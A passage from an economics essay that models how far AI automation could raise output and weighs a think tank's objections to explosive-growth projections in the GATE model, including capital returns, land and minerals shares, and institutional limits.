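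$$(1-f)^{-2.54}$$

compared with an economy in which people do everything. If AI can do 30% of tasks, the limit is a factor of 2.5. At 50% it is 5.8, and at 90% about 345. If people can't change tasks, the last two limits fall to 2.9 and 35. Once ordinary capital has caught up, output rises by the same factor as labour.

If AI automated only half of all tasks, output could therefore grow by 30% a year for less than seven years before reaching the limit. If slow investment spread the same gain over 20 years, growth would average about 9% a year. After that, growth would depend on the number of people and on how quickly they became more productive at the tasks they still did. Adjustment costs and delays would change when the economy reached the limit, but not the limit itself or the growth rate afterwards.

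With only 30% of tasks automated, output could grow at the 20% rate of GATE's early years for about five years at most, so growth that fast continues only if AI keeps learning new tasks. If that learning took decades, there would be plenty of time to build factories, and construction delays would hardly matter.

### Whether accumulation can go on

The Foundation for American Innovation doubts that capital accumulation could sustain growth, even after full automation. In models where output depends only on capital, steady growth requires output to be exactly proportional to capital. Growth eventually fades if the exponent on capital is slightly below 1 and accelerates to infinity if it is slightly above. The think tank regards explosive growth as a trivial consequence of this assumption.

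The exponent matters a lot for the distant future but less for the first few decades. Suppose the capital stock starts out growing at a continuous rate of 0.30, with 5% depreciation. If the exponent is 0.95, growth falls to 0.26, the threshold for explosive growth, only after the stock has grown tenfold, and it is still 0.20 after the stock has grown a thousandfold. But if the exponent is 0.7, growth drops below the threshold before the stock has grown by half.

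The best reply to the objection is that diminishing returns today come mainly from a shortage of workers. If someone copies a factory along with its workers, power supply and suppliers, there is no obvious reason to expect the copy to produce less. Builders can't copy land and minerals, so the exponent depends on how important they are. GATE lets users set the share for land and minerals anywhere from 0 to 0.3, which corresponds to an exponent from 1 to 0.7, and the default is 0. That default is too favorable to explosive growth, because Binder's mining estimates show that poorer ores would have some effect. But the estimates don't suggest a share anywhere near 0.3 during the first few doublings.

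The think tank also points to Qatar, where an almost unlimited supply of migrant workers has made an extra worker worth very little. This is a good objection to models that add digital workers much faster than equipment, as GATE does in its first years, but a weaker one to models that expand both together, as Binder's tables require. When both expand together, the usefulness of extra workers depends on how quickly equipment can multiply, and adjustment costs matter more than they do in GATE's default run.

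If returns diminish, slow investment lowers peak growth and makes the expansion last longer, because the capital stock takes more years to reach the size at which returns become poor. It doesn't change the growth rate the economy eventually settles at. Growth could stay below 30% throughout the expansion and still make the economy many times larger.

The think tank also objects that research yields less and less, which could prevent acceleration in the model of Davidson and colleagues. The objection matters less for GATE, which already includes diminishing returns to research on chips and algorithms.

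The think tank's last argument concerns how much change people and institutions could tolerate. It points out that China grew from a low base, and that a car accelerating from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds is much safer than one going from 60 to 600 in the same time. None of these models includes courts, voters or planning offices. If they only made each project take longer, they would slow growth without ending it, as a construction delay does. But if they limited the number of projects approved each year, growth would fall towards zero as the economy got larger, however cheap and quick construction became.
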